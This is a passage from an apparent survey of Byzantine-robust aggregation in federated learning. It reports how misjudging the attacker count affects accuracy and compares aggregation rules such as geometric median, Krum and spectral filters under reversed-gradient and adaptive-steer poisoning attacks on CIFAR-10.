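| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 75.0% | 77.9% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 points on the most uneven data and about two on the rest. An operator who is unsure should therefore guess high, although a guess of seven lowered accuracy by 22 points when the data was very uneven and there were no attackers. Underestimating would probably do less harm against subtler attacks than it did against random noise, because a single small shift that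 gets through does less damage than a huge vector.

The size of the penalty depends on the rule. Wang and colleagues found that their cutoff rule did about as well with f̂ set to the largest number the rule can tolerate, just under half the clients, as with the true number.

### Comparisons under tailored attacks

Tripathi and colleagues compared nine rules on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with ten clients per round, two of them attackers. Several of the rules are spectral defences, which identify the few directions in which honest updates mostly vary and treat movement in other directions as suspicious. One attack, adaptive-steer, keeps its updates within those few directions to avoid detection. The table shows accuracy averaged over all training rounds, which is lower than final accuracy.

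| Rule | No attack | Reversed gradients | Adaptive-steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 49.1% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Spectral filter (DnC-PMF) | 51.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Spectral clustering (DnC-Cluster) | 46.5% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

The geometric median came first in six of the seven settings, including the one without an attack, but lost 18 points under adaptive-steer. The spectral filter, one of the attack's intended targets, lost less than one point. SpectralKrum, the paper's own method, also withstood adaptive-steer, but did much worse than the geometric median when attackers flipped labels. Clustering collapsed under both attacks in the table.

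SpectralKrum's result is encouraging, but the attackers used fixed strategies. Tripathi and colleagues warn that an attacker who tracked the server's estimate of the usual directions in real time might defeat it more effectively. Most tests of bucketing, mixing and adaptive clipping used attacks designed for other rules and tuned at most the attacks' strength, so their results may be too optimistic, as centred clipping's early results were.
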